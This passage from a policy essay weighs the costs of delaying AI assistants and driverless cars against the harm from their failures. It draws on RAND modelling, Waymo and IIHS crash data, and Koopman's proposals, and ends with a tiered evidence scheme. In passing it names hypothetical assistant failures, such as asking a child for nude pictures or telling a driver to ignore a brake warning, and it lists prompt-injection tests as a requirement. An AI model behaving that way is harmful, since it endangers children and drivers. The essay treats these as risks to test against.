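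The second assistant should wait, even though it fails a hundred times less often than the talking assistant. Testing it would justify a delay of up to eight weeks. The talking assistant should go ahead unless its average failure causes more than $250 of harm. The average could exceed that if some failures involved asking a child for nude pictures or telling a driver to ignore a brake warning.

The answer for the second assistant can change if drivers are able to cancel its actions. If they caught 99 in every 100 dangerous ones, the average harm would fall to $5,000. The extra week would then prevent only $16,000 of harm, and the company should release the assistant. Drivers might cancel a wrong destination in time, but not a sudden turn.

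Being able to withdraw the product helps less. Suppose the company could switch the feature off everywhere after the first dangerous failure. Over four million requests, the chance of at least one such failure would be 98% without the extra testing and 55% with it. The testing would prevent about $216,000 of harm, barely more than a week's benefit. But the company would switch the feature off only after somebody had suffered the first failure.

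After a public failure, the current failure probability is the least certain number in the table, because the company's previous estimate was probably wrong. The sums also don't show who gains and who loses, such as when a cyclist may be injured for a driver's convenience.

### Lives lost while a safer system waits

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the main case against long delays in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing sales of driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never saved lives in the long term, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

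In an example from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If they go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000, even though people adopt them faster. The difference averages 26,000 lives for each year of delay.

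*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that users supply the assumptions about how quickly people adopt self-driving cars and how quickly the cars improve, so the model's results are not forecasts. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

Two assumptions limit what the study implies for a gate. It assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, which is partly what a gate exists to find out. Its conclusion also depends on cars needing widespread use to improve, and Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement without it implausible. Rapid improvement before release is much more plausible for a chatbot, because a company can test it in thousands of simulated conversations overnight.

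The study is still a good argument against demanding near-perfection. Kalra and Paddock showed that test driving alone cannot provide direct proof of a low death rate before release, so a gate that required such proof would keep every new driverless car off the road.

Others have since made the case more strongly. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* argues that once a maker has a safety record like Waymo's, remaining problems cannot "excuse delay". R Street's *Slow approval of self-driving cars is costing lives* objects to legislative limits on similar grounds. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares expanding driverless cars to ending a medical trial early because the treatment works so well. The same passage notes that researchers also stop trials for unexpected harm, so the comparison also supports pausing a use that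 has gone wrong.

### What the crash studies cover

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer of these and 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Austin's rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was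 small.

Koopman and Widen warn that such comparisons can make a new robotaxi look better by setting it against older cars with fewer safety features. Insurance data partly address this concern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

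But Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them. The reduction in injury crashes may also be smaller there. Of the 841 injury crashes avoided, about 63% would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections or crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, all of which are rare on freeways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier study, covering 56.7 million miles, also found that the largest reduction was in intersection crashes.

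Waymo's method also counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing touched the Waymo, the comparison would leave out that crash, regardless of the Waymo's role.

### Known hazards and limited holds

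Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle's average safety does not excuse a specific, correctable hazard. A person who has saved a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Recalls likewise usually concern a particular dangerous behaviour, whatever the vehicle's overall crash rate.

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and gives robotaxis entering closed work zones as an example. He imagines driverless cars cutting US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every remaining victim a child on a school crossing. He expects the public to reject that outcome.

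The example is less decisive than it looks. The sensible response would be to keep the cars in service but away from schools until engineers had corrected the fault. Withdrawing them would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, and public anger does not show that withdrawal would be right. When a system is safe on average but has a known hazard, there is good reason to keep it running and restrict the use that causes the hazard.

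California's restriction on Waymo follows this approach. Waymo's total mileage rose from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, an average of about 3.9 million miles a week. (Popa's figure of 170 million for June was probably the December total.) Stopping the whole service would therefore lead to about 12 more injury crashes a week if human drivers covered the same miles. But the state stopped only driverless freeway driving, and the reductions in crashes that Waymo has documented are all on other roads.

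A limited hold still has risks. Some passengers will use human-driven cars on the freeway instead, and a Waymo that avoids the freeway may take a more dangerous road. Nobody can estimate these risks well until Waymo publishes a freeway comparison.

A second failure could do far more harm than a hold. Kalra told RAND that if even a fairly safe self-driving car crashed, the backlash could halt the industry, with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Groves feared that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

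In RAND's example, a 20-year setback leads to 520,000 additional deaths, and an average year of delay leads to 26,000. Waiting a year would therefore save lives overall if it lowered the chance of such a setback by more than five percentage points. This threshold is rough because the deaths would not be spread evenly across the years, and nobody knows how much a year of testing would lower that chance. Cruise's programme closed after a serious failure, though money also played a large part.

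### Openness and new versions

A strict gate could punish companies for being open. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and its competitors do not. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that the national crash database doesn't include mileage. If regulators stop the company that reports its failures but not a competitor whose crash rate is unknown, other companies will share less.

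Regulators could fix this by requiring the same data from every company. A company that does not publish its exposure and failure counts should not be allowed to expand, whether or not it has failed in public. Regulators could also shorten the hold for a company that finds and reports the fault itself.

Frequent updates can also make test results outdated soon after a test ends. If a company replaces its model every eight weeks and a test takes six, the results apply to the current model for only two weeks. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made a similar point about Waymo's driving record, since the company keeps changing its software and vehicles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

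A company that dismisses last spring's failures because its software has changed cannot consistently rely on its crash record from the same period. Waymo defends combining data from different versions of its system by arguing that dividing the miles would leave too little data for each. It also says that researchers often combine data from several makers' cars when they study a feature such as automatic braking. Combining the data is reasonable for estimating the technology's overall effect, but it does not show that the latest version is safe.

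A new version may lack the old fault, but it may also share it, as in Waymo's November recall of both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. A company can check by rerunning its tests for the known fault. For a chatbot this could take hours, so frequent updates are a reason to automate the tests rather than skip them.

### A higher bar or a different one

Some experts want a higher bar for any expansion. Reimer told Sataua that expanding robotaxi companies need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite research suggesting that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 20 times fewer serious ones. The research Koopman and Widen cite concerns what people will accept from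 any driverless car, so it does not justify treating a company differently because it has failed.

Koopman proposes several minimum requirements. Every company would have to meet all of them, so a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on another. One requirement is that the system has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall, because a company with a known fault has not met the ordinary standard.

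A recent failure should change the evidence required, but not the level of safety required. Koopman and Widen observe that courts decide guilt on the facts of a case and consider a person's history mainly when choosing the penalty. A company's history is more useful for predicting how its product will behave than a person's history is for deciding guilt. Under Littlewood and Wright's method, software that has failed once needs more successful trials to meet the same target. Those trials should concentrate on the known fault, because the doubt is greatest there.

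A newcomer may have a clean record only because few people have used its product. Demanding far more evidence from the company that failed could push customers towards a competitor whose safety nobody has measured. Newcomers should therefore have to pass tests for faults that are already public. Every robotaxi company now knows that closed freeway lanes can cause failures, so a regulator could reasonably test all of the companies on that.

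Kalra gave a different reason for leniency towards newcomers, in remarks that Consumer Watchdog reproduces. Kalra said society lets new human drivers onto the road with fairly modest skills because they need practice to improve. Koopman answers that young drivers are a small share of traffic and mature within a few years, whereas a large fleet could fill a city with equally immature drivers. Kalra's comparison therefore supports a small first release better than a large one.

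A higher evidence bar for the whole product makes sense if a company has misled regulators or its fixes keep failing, because the doubt then extends beyond the known fault.

### Evidence graded by authority

The scheme below combines the arguments here with practices in software, cars and aviation. It is not an existing standard, and no regulator has adopted it. Each level adds to the requirements of the previous one.

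| What the system may do | Evidence about the known fault | Evidence for the new setting | Release and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | A tested cause; failure counts on held-out cases, using the exact version for release | Conversations with likely users, including children; distraction tests if the user is driving | The company decides, publishes the counts and releases in stages |
| Act on accounts | Proof that reported actions really happened | Tests of mistaken identity, cancellation and prompt injection | An outside tester checks the results; users confirm payments and messages |
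| Control equipment that could hurt someone | Tests with deliberately introduced faults | A hazard analysis, a safety case and an override that works without the model | An independent reviewer must agree |
| Drive | Counts of distinct hazards handled correctly, with trained specialists aboard | Separate evidence for each type of road | A public authority approves each stage; one repeat of the failure stops the affected use |

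The most harmful thing a system could do should determine its level of scrutiny. An assistant that controls only music needs no independent safety reviewer because it carries little risk. A talking toy for small children or a chatbot that advises on medicine doses should have an outside tester even though it only talks, because following bad advice can be fatal.

A company can also release a limited version of a product while it gathers evidence for a fuller one. In July 2025, for example, Tesla could have offered a version of Grok that could only talk, provided xAI had first published its failure counts and tested the assistant with families in cars.

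For Waymo, the scheme would have required evidence about closed lanes before public freeway rides resumed in the summer.
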